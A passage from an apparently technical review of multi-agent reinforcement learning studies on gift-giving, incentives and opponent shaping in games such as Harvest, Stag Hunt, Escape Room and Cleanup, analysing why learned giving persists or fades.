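In Christoffersen and colleagues' work, the contract changes the agents' rewards directly, and the agents cannot break it. Enforcing it requires identifying who departed from the plan, either from their actions or the effects on the environment. This is easy in a simulation, where the same program computes the apples and the payments. Agents with separate owners would need someone to run the system, and if they had to fund it voluntarily, second-order free-riding would return.

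## Simulations in which giving is an ordinary action

Agents that cannot sign contracts have to learn by trial and error whether giving benefits them. Several research groups have simulated agents that can give as one of their ordinary actions, like moving or gathering, and nothing in the agents' design favours giving.

### Harvest under four rules

Lupu and Precup trained ten agents in Harvest for about 7,000 episodes under each of four rules: no gifts, zero-sum gifts, a fixed budget and a replenishable budget. They used four sets of hyperparameters, the learning settings researchers choose in advance, and tested the agents trained with each set in ten episodes with random starting positions. The ten episodes help even out lucky starts, but only the four sets give any idea of how much training runs differ.

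Besides the agents' average return, they measured sustainability (the average step at which agents collect their apples) and peace (the average number of agents not tagged out of the field). A group that strips the field early has low sustainability.

For the first 1,000 episodes, agents did about equally well under all four rules. Returns then collapsed just as far in the groups with budgeted gifts as in those without gifts, and stayed low in both from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. This is the tragedy of the commons, in which agents that have learned to gather fast destroy the resource they all depend on. The zero-sum groups dipped only slightly and reached their best performance by about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

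The groups all ended up in much the same state. As in Perolat and colleagues' original experiments, the agents learned to tag one another so often that only as many remained in the field as the apples could support. Peace settled at the same value under every rule, while the rate of giving fell towards zero. Zero-sum gifts therefore changed the course of training, but by the end tagging was protecting the apples.

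### Forced gifts and early tagging

Lupu and Precup attribute the zero-sum groups' success partly to the fact that these agents learned to tag early. An exploring agent sometimes sends a gift at random, and under the zero-sum rule it loses 1 whenever somebody is in range. It can avoid the loss by tagging whoever is in front of it.

A rough calculation shows how large this incentive might be. Suppose an agent explores on half of its steps and picks the gifting beam on a tenth of those. It then sends 50 random gifts over an episode of 1,000 steps. Tagging a lone target in front of it removes the target for 25 steps, in which the agent would have sent 1.25 random gifts on average, so one shot saves up to that many. Once the agent explores on only 5 per cent of its steps, the saving drops to about 0.13, but by then the agent has learned to aim. The saving is smaller if the target is also facing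 the agent, because the target's own random gifts would have reached the agent.

The measurements fit this account. Peace fell much earlier in the zero-sum groups. Yet during most of the other groups' collapse, zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifts and less than half as often as agents with budgets. They removed more agents with fewer shots, so their aim must have been better. The other groups had to learn how the beam worked while they were running out of apples.

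The two beams also have the same range, and Lupu and Precup conjecture that an agent's network learns this range once and uses it for both. Agents with budgets needed somewhat fewer shots than agents without gifts, which supports the conjecture. The zero-sum rule gives the clearest signal of range, because the giver is penalized if and only if someone is in range. A budgeted gift brings the giver no reward or penalty, and it has no effect when the allowance is empty, even if others are in range.

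On this account, zero-sum gifts helped because random exploration forced agents to give and the gifting beam had the same range as the tagging beam. Whether the other agents gained anything did not matter. Lupu and Precup did not test a beam that subtracts 1 from its user's reward for each hit and gives the target nothing. If agents with that beam also avoided the collapse, the benefit would have come from the penalty and not from the gift.

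### Greed that set in more slowly

Tagging did not seem to explain the whole difference, because the zero-sum groups still gathered more sustainably than the others at the same level of peace. Lupu and Precup therefore took networks saved at intervals during training and ran them in Harvest with both beams switched off. They did not retrain the agents, which took whichever remaining action had the highest estimate.

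Without the beams, all the groups became greedy during training and never recovered. Lupu and Precup regard this as the Nash equilibrium of the game without tagging, since an agent that spares apples only leaves them for others. But the zero-sum agents became greedy more slowly. Between about episodes 1,500 and 3,000, they still left some isolated apples alone, and their rate of giving levelled off as they grew greedier. Lupu and Precup believe the agents were using gifts to encourage one another's restraint.

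This would be the most interesting finding in the study, but it has at least two other explanations. The first is that the zero-sum agents had learned in a less crowded field, because they had been tagging one another for longer. With fewer competitors, an agent that leaves an apple is more likely to eat what grows beside it, so it benefits from its own restraint. Switching off the beams prevents tagging during the test, but the agents keep whatever they learned while tagging was available.

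The other possibility is that many of the gifts in this period reached nobody. The rate of giving counts every use of the gifting action, and a zero-sum agent loses nothing by using it when no one is in range. Agents may have used the action to wait, as agents with empty budgets did. Showing that agents were rewarding restraint would require counting the gifts that reached someone and checking whether they went more often to agents that had just left an apple alone.

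### How well the best-response explanation fits

The best-response explanation and the immediate penalty for giving both fit the curves for zero-sum gifts. The penalty would teach even a short-sighted agent to stop giving, whether or not its gifts would have benefited it later.

Budgeted gifts carry no penalty, so they could have provided a better test, but the measured rate of giving is hard to interpret. An agent needs only 4 per cent of its 1,000 steps to give away its whole fixed budget of 40, so a low rate is compatible with giving everything available. Lupu and Precup explain the giving that remained at the end of training as agents with empty budgets using the gifting action to wait. Under the fixed budget, however, an agent's budget is empty only after it has used the gifting action 40 times in that episode. Agents that waited in this way had therefore either kept giving or used most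 of their gifts without reaching another agent. The explanation works better for the replenishable budget, which starts each episode at zero.

Lupu and Precup did not run a version in which agents could recognise one another, though they wanted to study one next. Their results therefore don't show whether giving would have declined if agents could have withheld gifts from those that gave nothing.

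### Stag Hunts with and without gifts

Although giving faded in Harvest, the groups in which giving reduced the giver's own reward did better for part of their training. Wang and colleagues looked for a similar effect in much simpler games, testing whether gifts during training could steer agents towards the better of two equilibria, even if the agents had stopped giving by the time they reached it.

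Each agent in their Stag Hunt is a Deep Q-Network that chooses between hunting and foraging and, in half of the experiments, also between giving 10 and giving nothing. Two hunters get 2 each, and a forager gets 1 whatever its partner does. A lone hunter gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. The larger this loss, the surer an agent has to be of its partner before hunting is worthwhile. If the partner hunts with probability *p* and a lone hunter gets *r*, hunting is better than foraging when

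2*p* + *r*(1 − *p*) > 1, which simplifies to *p* > (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*).

The table gives this threshold for each version, together with the percentage of 1,024 training runs that ended with both agents hunting:

| Version | Lone hunter gets | Partner must hunt more than | Both hunt, without gifts | Both hunt, with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| **Medium risk** | −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
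| **High risk** | −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

The agents' exploration probably accounts for much of the pattern without gifts. At the start of training, an agent chooses at random in 30 per cent of rounds. Half of these random choices are to hunt, so an agent that prefers hunting hunts in about 85 per cent of rounds. This is enough to make hunting worthwhile for its partner at low risk, but at medium or high risk, even two agents that both start out preferring to hunt are at first better off foraging. At low risk, one would expect a success rate of about a quarter if each agent were equally likely to start with either preference and success required both to start out preferring to hunt.

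With gifts, only about a fifth of runs reached the better equilibrium, joint hunting, at every level of risk. The gifts therefore made the most difference where hunting alone was most dangerous. Wang and colleagues also found that gifts had to be larger in riskier games to have this effect.

At low risk, agents did slightly worse with gifts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder, and that uncertainty about the partner favours foraging. But the gap is only 3.4 percentage points. If each condition had 1,024 runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time.

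In another game, Assurance, agents that choose differently both get 0. The success rate there rose from 56.8 to 63.3 per cent with gifts. In two games with equally good equilibria, the agents reached one of them in every run, with or without gifts.

Gifts helped less in larger groups. In the versions with three and four agents, each agent picks one action to play against all the others and receives the average payoff. At medium risk, gifts raised the success rate by 12.8 percentage points with two agents, by 4.3 with three (from 7.8 to 12.1 per cent) and by 2.3 with four (from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent).

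The last version repeats the medium-risk game for ten rounds and lets each agent observe its partner's previous action. Joint hunting was the outcome in 19.7 per cent of runs with gifts and in none of the runs without them, a result Wang and colleagues called preliminary. Giving can be part of an equilibrium when the game repeats, but they reported only how often the agents ended up hunting, so the result is not evidence that giving lasted.

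### How gifts that vanish can change the outcome

In the Stag Hunt, joint hunting is stable without gifts, so gifts only have to get the agents there. Some starting policies lead to joint hunting and others lead to joint foraging. The set of starting policies that leads to an outcome is called that outcome's basin of attraction, and gifts can move the boundary between the two basins.

Wang and colleagues calculated these basins for a simplified learner. It has a score for each of four actions: hunting, foraging, hunting with a gift and foraging with a gift. The higher an action's score, the more often the agent chooses it. Learning changes the score of action *j* at the rate

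π*ⱼ*(*u*ⱼ − *ū*),

where π*ⱼ* is the probability of choosing the action, *u*ⱼ is its expected payoff, and *ū* is the expected payoff of the agent's current policy as a whole. Actions that do better than average become more likely, and an action the agent already chooses often changes faster. They ran the system from many starting points, with gifts from 1 to 20. Gifts enlarged the basin of joint hunting at all three levels of risk, and larger gifts generally enlarged it more.

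The expected gift has no effect on what the recipient learns, because the partner gives without knowing what the recipient will do. It raises the payoff of all four actions, and therefore the average, by the same amount, so it cancels out of *u*ⱼ − *ū*. Wang and colleagues describe a gift as reducing the recipient's risk, since a lone hunter that loses 6 and receives 10 is left with 4. But a forager would receive the same 10 and end up with 11.

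In these equations, the effect of gifts must therefore come from what givers lose. Suppose that both agents hunt 80 per cent of the time at medium risk, and that each gives 10 in half of all rounds, whichever action it takes. Hunting is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 and foraging is worth 1, so without gifts both agents would gradually give up hunting.

Each agent loses an average of 5 per round by giving, which lowers its average payoff to −4.48, not counting the gifts it receives. Hunting without giving is now better than average by 4.88, and foraging without giving by 5.48. But the agent hunts without giving in 40 per cent of rounds and forages without giving in only 10 per cent, so the score for hunting rises at a rate of 0.4 × 4.88 = 1.95, and the score for foraging at only 0.1 × 5.48 = 0.55.

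As the agents learn to stop giving, they mostly hunt instead. In the equations, the probability of hunting soon passes 87.5 per cent, the threshold above which hunting is the better choice even without gifts. The same process favours foraging in agents that start out foraging more often, but most of those would have ended up foraging anyway.

Throwing away 10 would have the same effect in this model as giving it to the partner. Deep Q-Networks may behave differently, because they learn from a store of past rounds. An agent that hunts alone and receives a gift records a payoff of 4, which is higher than the 1 it recorded for foraging before its partner began to give. Receiving gifts could then make hunting seem less risky, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but only because the agent wrongly attributes the gift to hunting. Their experiments don't separate this effect from that of the giver's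 loss. As in Harvest, a version in which agents can throw reward away would separate the two.

Wang and colleagues also followed a single run in which the agents began with a strong preference for giving. The gifts died out during training, and the agents ended up hunting together. This works in the Stag Hunt because the game has a better equilibrium for the agents to reach. A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no better equilibrium, so cooperation would not outlast the gifts.

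### Tokens that triple when passed on

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a large collection of multi-agent test environments, including Gift Refinements, a task in which giving can increase the agents' total reward. Agents pick up tokens, which they can convert at any time into 1 reward each. An agent can instead fire a token at another agent, which receives three tokens of a more refined type. If the recipient gives those away, each triples again, so one raw token can become nine. After that, giving a token transfers it without multiplying it.

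The task is modelled on the Trust Game from behavioural economics, in which one player sends money to another, who receives three times the amount and decides how much to return. Suppose agent A picks up a token and gives it to B. B now has three tokens and gives one back, which becomes three. A ends up with three tokens and B with two. If A had kept the first token, A would have had one and B none, but once A gave it away, B could have kept all three.

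When a gift refines a token, the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. This is the same ratio as in the earlier examples of repeated giving, so reciprocity requires a discount factor of at least one third between one exchange and the next. Agapiou and colleagues had all their agents discount future reward by 1 per cent per step, so two agents would have to exchange tokens again within about 109 steps for reciprocity to be worthwhile.

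Agapiou and colleagues test trained agents by placing them among unfamiliar ones. The strangers always give in some of the tests for this task and never give in others. Those that give keep giving even if they get nothing back, so a trained agent can free-ride on them. None of the strangers gives conditionally, although the same collection includes Tit-for-Tat partners for its version of the Stag Hunt. An agent could therefore do well in these tests without learning to give back to a stranger whose giving depends on it.

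In *SocialJax*, groups of five agents learned a version of the task with the same tripling rule. When each agent received only its own reward, the agents almost never gave. They received an average of 0.03 tokens from others and earned a return of 105. When all five received a common reward, they received 28.37 tokens and earned 505, which shows that agents can learn the task. Passing on a raw token gains the team two tokens, so an agent with a common reward loses nothing overall by giving.

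Between these extremes, the researchers made agents exchange fixed shares of their reward, as Willis and colleagues had proposed. The table shows how much weight an agent then puts on another's reward, compared with a weight of 1 on its own:

| Weight on each other agent's reward | Share of own reward kept | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 105 |
| 1/4 | 50% | 184 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 299 |
| 3/4 | 25% | 342 |
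| 1 (common reward) | 20% | 505 |

When agents did not fully share their rewards, the return fell more steeply in this task than in any other, which *SocialJax* attributes to especially strong incentives to free-ride. This may be only part of the explanation. With a weight of *w* on the recipient's reward, passing on a raw token changes the reward the giver learns from by 3*w* − 1, so giving is worthwhile whenever *w* is above one third. The giver gains 0.5 at a weight of one half and 1.25 at three quarters. Withholding the gift at these weights is therefore no longer in the agent's own interest, yet the groups still earned far less than with a common reward. One possible reason is that finding a partner and firing the beam take time, which a small gain may not justify. A small gain may also be harder to learn from.

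A second result suggests that learning to give is difficult in itself. Value Decomposition Networks, one of the algorithms compared, trains all the agents to maximise the team's total, so every agent would benefit from giving and none has a reason to free-ride. Yet its agents received an average of only 0.01 tokens from one another, even fewer than the self-interested agents did.

The researchers also mixed agents from the common-reward group with agents from the self-interested group and compared their returns. An agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, and by defecting if some of them defected. The researchers therefore classify the task as a kind of Stag Hunt, in which agents defect out of fear rather than greed. This result is hard to reconcile with strong incentives to free-ride, because a free-rider does best when everyone else gives.

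However, the comparison involves only two policies, and the self-interested agents had learned in a world with almost no gifts, so they may never have learned to stay close to givers and collect their gifts. An agent that did this, passed on the tokens that could still triple and kept the rest might earn more than an agent following either policy. Testing whether cooperating is a best response here would require training a new agent among fixed cooperators and seeing whether it gives.

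## Simulations in which agents learn what their gifts do

Learning agents might stop giving even when giving would benefit them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that an ordinary learning algorithm is poorly suited to learning what a gift achieves, because it adjusts an agent to collect more reward within a single episode. A gift changes the recipient's behavior only after the recipient has updated its policy, usually many times over many episodes. The giver therefore loses reward when it gives and gains reward in later episodes, but its algorithm does not attribute the later gain to the gift.

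A better learning algorithm could be enough to sustain giving if agents keep their reward merely because they fail to learn what gifts do. But if keeping is the best response, they will go on keeping until someone changes the rules.

### The Escape Room

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game. Agents start in a room with a lever and a door, and the door opens only if *M* of them pull the lever. An agent that leaves through the open door earns 10 and ends the episode, while each agent at the lever loses 1. If too few agents pull the lever, any agent that moves loses 1. The best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents and *M* = 1, and 10 − 2 = 8 with three agents and *M* = 2.

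An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 while another agent collects the 10, so no agent has an incentive to pull it. Suppose agent A can give 2 to agent B after seeing B head for the lever. B would then earn 1 and A would keep 8, so both would do better than if they stayed where they were. But once B is on its way, A earns 10 if it keeps its reward and only 8 if it gives, so within that episode giving only reduces A's reward.

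In 20 training runs, ordinary agents without gifts never found the cooperative solution. Agents with a "give reward" action sometimes did, but results varied widely from run to run. In a one-sided version, where only A can use the door and only B can pull the lever, ordinary agents with the gift action failed to cooperate.

Yang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by lengthening the giver's horizon. In the one-sided game, they trained a giver that kept its policy fixed for many episodes while the recipient learned, then updated once on the reward it earned in test episodes at the end. This giver learned to cooperate, though slowly. The test is confounded because the recipient used a different learning algorithm from the recipients in the other experiments. The giver's final score also counted only reward from the environment, so its gifts did not reduce the reward it trained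 on.

### Best responses over a whole training run

Suppose that training lasts 1,000 episodes and that B, while still exploring, pulls the lever in 50 of the first 100. If A keeps everything, it earns 10 in each of those 50 episodes. B learns that the lever only costs it reward, and A earns nothing in the remaining 900, for a total of 500. If A gives 2 each time, it earns 400 in the first 100 episodes. B learns to pull the lever every time, and A earns 8 in each of the other 900, for a total of 7,600. After 100 episodes the giver is 100 behind, and by the end it is 7,100 ahead. (The numbers are invented.)

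Both explanations can therefore be right about the same gift. Lupu and Precup's claim about best responses assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed, in which case A should keep its reward. Yang and colleagues assume only that the way the others learn is fixed, so the others' policies can still change, and A should give.

The second case resembles the earlier exchange of gifts for restraint, in which B stopped cooperating if A failed to give. Here B doesn't need such a strategy, because pulling the lever becomes a loss for B when the gifts stop, and its learning algorithm gradually makes it pull the lever less often. The gift must be worth at least 1 to B, and A can give almost 10 and still gain if it puts enough weight on later episodes.

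The argument holds only if the giver gets much of the benefit. That is doubtful in Harvest, where eight other agents would share any extra apples.

### How LIO adjusts its gifts

Yang and colleagues' method is called Learning to Incentivize Others, or LIO. Each agent has an ordinary policy and, separately, an incentive function. This is a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions, and returns a gift for each of them, from zero up to a cap of 2 or 3. Training repeats four steps:

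1. The agents play an episode, and their incentive functions send gifts.
2. Each agent updates its policy in the usual way, counting the gifts it received as reward.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver estimates how its reward in the second episode would have changed if its gifts in the first had been slightly different, and adjusts its incentive function accordingly.

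The fourth step relies on the chain rule from calculus. If *g* is the gift, θ the recipient's policy after its update, and *J* the reward the giver gets from the environment in the second episode, the incentive function changes in the direction of

(∂θ/∂*g*) × (∂*J*/∂θ) − λ × ∂*L*/∂*g*,

where *L* is the total given away in the first episode and λ is the weight the designers put on that cost. The first factor measures how the gift changed what the recipient learned, and the second how much that change was worth to the giver.

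Suppose that in a simplified Escape Room, B pulls the lever with probability 0.2, A gives B 1.5 for each pull, and B's probability of pulling then rises by a tenth of its average gain from pulling. B gains a net 0.5 per pull, so the probability rises to 0.25. With a gift of 1.6, it would rise to 0.26, which would add 0.1 to A's reward in the second episode (0.01 × 10). A would give away only an extra 0.02 in the first episode (0.2 × 0.1), so it increases its gift even if λ is 1. Once B always pulls the lever, a larger gift can't raise the probability any further, and A starts to give less.

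When Yang and colleagues used the same episode for both updates instead of playing a second one, the giver earned less, its results varied more, and it gave more than it needed to.

### The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. The agents have no memory in this version, so each agent's policy is a single probability of cooperating.

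Without gifts, an agent gets 1 less reward by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does. If the partner gives *x* for cooperation and *y* for defection, the agent's probability of cooperating therefore changes in proportion to *x* − *y* − 1. A cooperating partner always brings the giver 2 more reward than a defecting one, so each update raises *x* and lowers *y*. Eventually *x* − *y* exceeds 1, and after that both agents cooperate more and more.

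The proof leaves out the cost of giving, as do the simulations of this game (λ = 0). Those simulations used a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99. At these values, the formulas in the proof imply that raising the gift for cooperation by 1 gains the giver 20 through the recipient's next update. The extra gifts cost 100 times the recipient's probability of cooperating. If this cost had full weight, the giver would cut its gifts whenever the recipient cooperated more than 20 per cent of the time.

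The gain looks small because LIO counts only the effect of one update on one episode. If the change in the recipient lasted more than five episodes, the giver would recover all the reward it gave away. LIO therefore shortens the learning problem but does not remove it. Yang and colleagues list the longer-term effects of gifts among their open questions.

Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2. When a LIO agent played an ordinary learning agent, the joint reward was close to −3. The LIO agent defected and used gifts to make its partner cooperate, as a lone promiser does in Jackson and Wilkie's theory. If the LIO agent gave just over 1, it would get slightly less than −1, about the same as from mutual cooperation, and its partner would get barely more than the −2 from mutual defection.

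### Results in the Escape Room and Cleanup

Over 20 runs, groups of LIO agents came close to the best possible totals in the Escape Room, which are 9 for two agents and 8 for three. They also solved a five-agent version in which three had to pull the lever. Agents using LOLA, an earlier method in which agents account for what others will learn when choosing their ordinary actions, succeeded only sometimes. In the one-sided game, a LOLA agent with a gift action reached the cooperative solution in two of 20 runs.

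In Cleanup, two LIO agents divided the work. One cleaned the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and gave reward to the cleaner. Together they collected far more apples than ordinary learning agents, including those with gift actions, and nearly as many as a single controller trained to maximise the total. The ordinary agents learned to clean but then competed for the apples. Each method had only five runs.

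Besides foresight, LIO agents differed from the comparison agents in how strongly the loss from giving affected their learning. An ordinary agent with a gift action lost the full amount of each gift. In Cleanup, the weight on this loss for a LIO agent, λ, was 0.0001, so a gift of 2 counted against its incentive function as 0.0002. In the Escape Room, the loss had full weight in the objective, but the incentive function adjusted to it with a learning rate a tenth as large as the one for the benefit. Yang and colleagues explain that a heavier weight drives gifts to zero before either agent has learned what gifts do. That supports their account of why learning is hard, but it also means that LIO succeeded in Cleanup when gifts barely counted against the incentive function that chose them. Ordinary agents whose gifts counted against them just as lightly would have made a better comparison.

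### Whether the gifts must continue

At the end of training in the Escape Room, the agents at the lever were still receiving gifts, and the agents that used the door received almost none. But the gifts did not always make up for the reward lost by pulling the lever. In the one-sided game, B ended up with an average reward below zero, so it would have done better by staying put. According to Yang and colleagues, B had already learned to pull the lever and now explored too little to discover that staying put was better. A recipient that kept exploring, or that joined another group, might well stop pulling the lever.

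Gifts can also become less accurate after long success. Yang and colleagues tested an apple-collecting agent from Cleanup with scripted partners at several points in training. Up to episode 35,000, it gave clearly more to a partner that cleared waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After episode 40,000 it rewarded misses too, probably because the partner it trained with no longer missed, so training no longer gave it examples of the difference.

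In theory, whether payments can stop depends on the game. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies an outside mediator that pays learning agents to move towards a chosen outcome. The paper assumes only that the agents have no regret, meaning that in the long run each does on average at least as well as the best single strategy would have done. If the chosen outcome is already a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium and each player acts once per round, the mediator can lead the agents there while its average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

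In the Stag Hunt from the first section, an agent whose partner deserts loses 1 by hunting. If the mediator promises slightly more than 1 to any hunter whose partner deserts, hunting becomes the better choice whatever the partner does, and once both agents hunt, the mediator owes nothing. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such solution, because with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent whose partner cooperates needs at least 1 more to cooperate as well, and the mediator has to pay this in every round.

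*K-Implementation* (2011), by Monderer and Tennenholtz, had already examined promises of this kind and shows how to find the cheapest set of payments that brings about a desired outcome. Zhang and colleagues credit the two with observing that only Nash equilibria can be reached without actually paying anyone. This fits Wang and colleagues' simulations, where gifts vanished and the agents went on hunting together. In the Escape Room, pulling the lever without a gift is not part of an equilibrium, so a well-informed recipient will need to be paid for as long as the game lasts.

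Zhang and colleagues prove that with any fixed total budget, the mediator fails if the game is long enough. Their method shrinks the average payment per round toward zero, in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, but the total still grows. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million cuts the average by about two thirds and multiplies the total by about 32. The mediator also has no interests of its own, whereas a player in its place would have to gain enough from the outcome to justify the payments.

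### When several agents benefit

Second-order free-riding cannot arise in two-agent Cleanup, but it can with more agents. The five-agent Escape Room is a mild case, since two agents can use the door and either could leave the giving to the other. But one of them could give all three agents at the lever slightly more than 1 each and still keep nearly 7, so it gains by giving even if the other gives nothing.

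Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that LIO learned to cooperate within two million steps in Cleanup with three agents but was less effective with more agents. Cooperation under learned incentives also rose and fell instead of settling. Their explanation is that some agents are the first to learn to reward cleaners, others benefit from the extra apples without giving, and the givers then learn to stop.

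They show the same mechanism in a simple game with ten agents, where agents can pay 0.35 to punish a defector. An agent that contributes and punishes earns 0.35 less per defector than one that only contributes. While any defectors remain, the learning gradient therefore always pushes agents to leave punishment to others, and once nobody punishes, defecting is again more profitable than contributing. The proof that giving is strictly dominated uses the same reasoning.

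Second-order free-riding may not explain all of the instability. In one of Yang and colleagues' Cleanup runs, the cleaner stopped cleaning for a while around episode 30,000, even though there were only two agents. Yang and colleagues attribute such lapses to exploration, which can lead an agent to receive gifts for the wrong actions.

Dong and colleagues stabilised cooperation by training agents that act alike to give alike. In a group of five, three agents collected apples and rewarded the two that cleaned. The training penalises an agent that keeps its reward while the other apple-collectors give, so it changes what the agents are trained to pursue. Givers also lost only a tenth of what recipients gained. When the researchers counted gifts received in training the incentive function, agents gave one another many gifts regardless of how anyone acted, and they performed worse in the game.

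Another comparison was less favourable to LIO. According to *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), LIO struggled in four simulated social dilemmas, including Cleanup, partly because researchers have to set the scale of the gifts by hand for each one. That paper, like Dong and colleagues' work, proposes a competing method, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

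### What a giver has to know

In its basic form, LIO uses the other agents' actual policies and learning updates. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their actions and then simulates how a gift would change them. This version solved the Escape Room with two and three agents, but more slowly. Each agent must still know or estimate what the others observe and what rewards they receive, and the method assumes that the others learn by reinforcement.

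*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) adds that LIO assumes full observability and needs a lot of experience to adapt. Lupu and Precup's Harvest agents could not see one another's actions or tell one another apart, so LIO would not work there without changes. LIO agents could also direct each gift at a particular agent, and most of their groups were much smaller. LIO's success elsewhere therefore does not prove that Lupu and Precup's agents stopped giving because of a learning failure.

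LIO is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions for their effect on what other agents will learn to do. Later methods require less knowledge of the other agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives agents long histories of play, which contain evidence of how the others are learning, and avoids the higher-order derivatives that earlier methods needed.

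A still simpler rule, Advantage Alignment, extends to more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains how it changes an agent's advantage, which is the amount by which an action does better than the agent expected. Agent *i* replaces its own advantage *A*ᵢ with

*A*ᵢ + βγ*H*ᵢ Σ *A*ⱼ, with the sum running over the other agents,

where *H*ᵢ is the discounted sum of *i*'s own earlier advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. An agent that has been doing better than expected thus learns to favour actions that benefit the others, and one that has been doing worse learns to favour actions that harm them.

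A zero-sum gift of 1 lowers *A*ᵢ by 1 and raises one other agent's advantage by 1, so the rule favours giving when βγ*H*ᵢ is more than 1. If β is 1 and γ is 0.99, the agent must recently have done better than expected by just over 1. But *H*ᵢ is the same for every recipient, so in a large group, an agent that had gained from B's restraint would be as inclined to reward a bystander as to reward B.

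*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) avoids this by having each agent keep a separate balance for every other agent. The balance records how far the other agent has raised or lowered its return, and the agent earns extra reward for responding in kind. But the designer supplies this extra reward, so the agent no longer needs to discover that reciprocity benefits it.

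Opponent shaping does not in itself favour cooperation, because an agent shapes others for its own benefit. The LIO agent, for example, rewarded an ordinary learner for cooperating while defecting itself. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies shaping to language models, looked for mutually beneficial outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma by changing the shaper's payoffs so that the shaper gained most from mutual cooperation. When the shaper instead received the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate and its partner to defect.

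### Gifts that nobody can see

An agent can fail to learn to give even when it loses nothing by giving. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put two agents on a small grid with a door for each and a single key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors are opened. To get the larger reward, the first agent must drop the key after using it so that the second can use it. The dropped key is a hidden gift because the second agent never learns whether it was left for it.

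The gift in this experiment is a key rather than reward, which helps separate the two explanations. An agent has no use for the key after opening its door. Dropping it loses the agent no reward and can earn it the larger reward, so free-riding cannot explain a failure to give.

Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine algorithms, running each ten times. Under all nine, the agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random, and under several they stopped dropping the key altogether. One of these was Value Decomposition Networks, under which agents had also failed to learn to pass on tokens in *SocialJax*. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

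Telling each agent its own previous action did help. With this information, the simplest algorithm, policy gradient, learned to share the key, though its success varied greatly. Policy gradient directly raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. The more complex algorithms that the researchers tested with this information still failed. When the researchers shuffled the order of the last eight actions, success fell almost to zero. The difficulty thus seems to lie at least partly in the giver's record of its own acts, not only in what the recipient cannot see. This is close to Yang and colleagues' explanation, except that here the act and its reward fall within one episode.

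The larger reward depends on another agent whose policy is also changing, so Malenfant and Richards added a correction to make learning steadier. The algorithm separates the shared reward from the individual one, calculates how the agent's policy should change to earn more of the shared part, scales this change by a measure of how certain the policy is at the final step, and adds it to the ordinary update. One version uses the other agent's policy for the scaling, while another, called self-correction, uses only the agent's own, on the grounds that both agents have the same best policy.

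Self-correction gave the most consistent results over 26,000 episodes. LOLA reached a similar typical success rate but was much less stable, and it requires access to the other agent's policy. Malenfant and Richards also tried changing the rewards directly. Agents learned faster with an extra reward for dropping the key after use, but they avoided the key when there was a penalty for holding on to it.

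Self-correction would be hard to apply to gifts in Harvest because it relies on a shared reward that the agent can separate from its own and that arrives only if the gift has worked. An apple is a private reward, and an agent that eats one cannot tell whether the apple grew because another agent had learned restraint from an earlier gift.

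## Simulations in which conditional giving or concern for others is built in

Agents do not have to learn what a gift achieves if their designers decide for them when to give. The designers can program an exchange rule into every agent, or make the agents value others' reward as well as their own. A rise in the group's total reward then shows that the rule works when every agent follows it, but few of the experiments examine whether an agent would follow it if given the choice.

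### Thanking and replying

In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents thank their neighbours when things go well. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, designed it for agents that can send messages to those nearby but do not know their goals. Each step of the simulation ends with an exchange:

1. An agent that finds its situation has not got worse sends every neighbour a token of fixed value *x*, which counts as reward.
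2. Each recipient adds the token to its own reward from the environment and checks its own situation. If this has not got worse, it replies with *x*, and otherwise with −*x*.
3. Each agent adds the largest token and the lowest reply it received to its reward, and learns from the sum.

The check compares what happened with what the agent expected. If *r* is the reward and *V* the agent's estimate of its future reward, the agent calculates

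*r* + γ*V*(after the step) − *V*(before the step),

where γ is the discount factor. A result of zero or more passes. Phan and colleagues also tried comparing the reward with the agent's past average, but this did much worse because it ignores delayed consequences.

Since only the lowest reply counts, a single dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise an agent, however many others are content.

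Their tests used the same Prisoner's Dilemma as Yang and colleagues' (−1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator). With tokens of 1, an agent learns from these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −2 |
| **Defect** | −1 | −2 |

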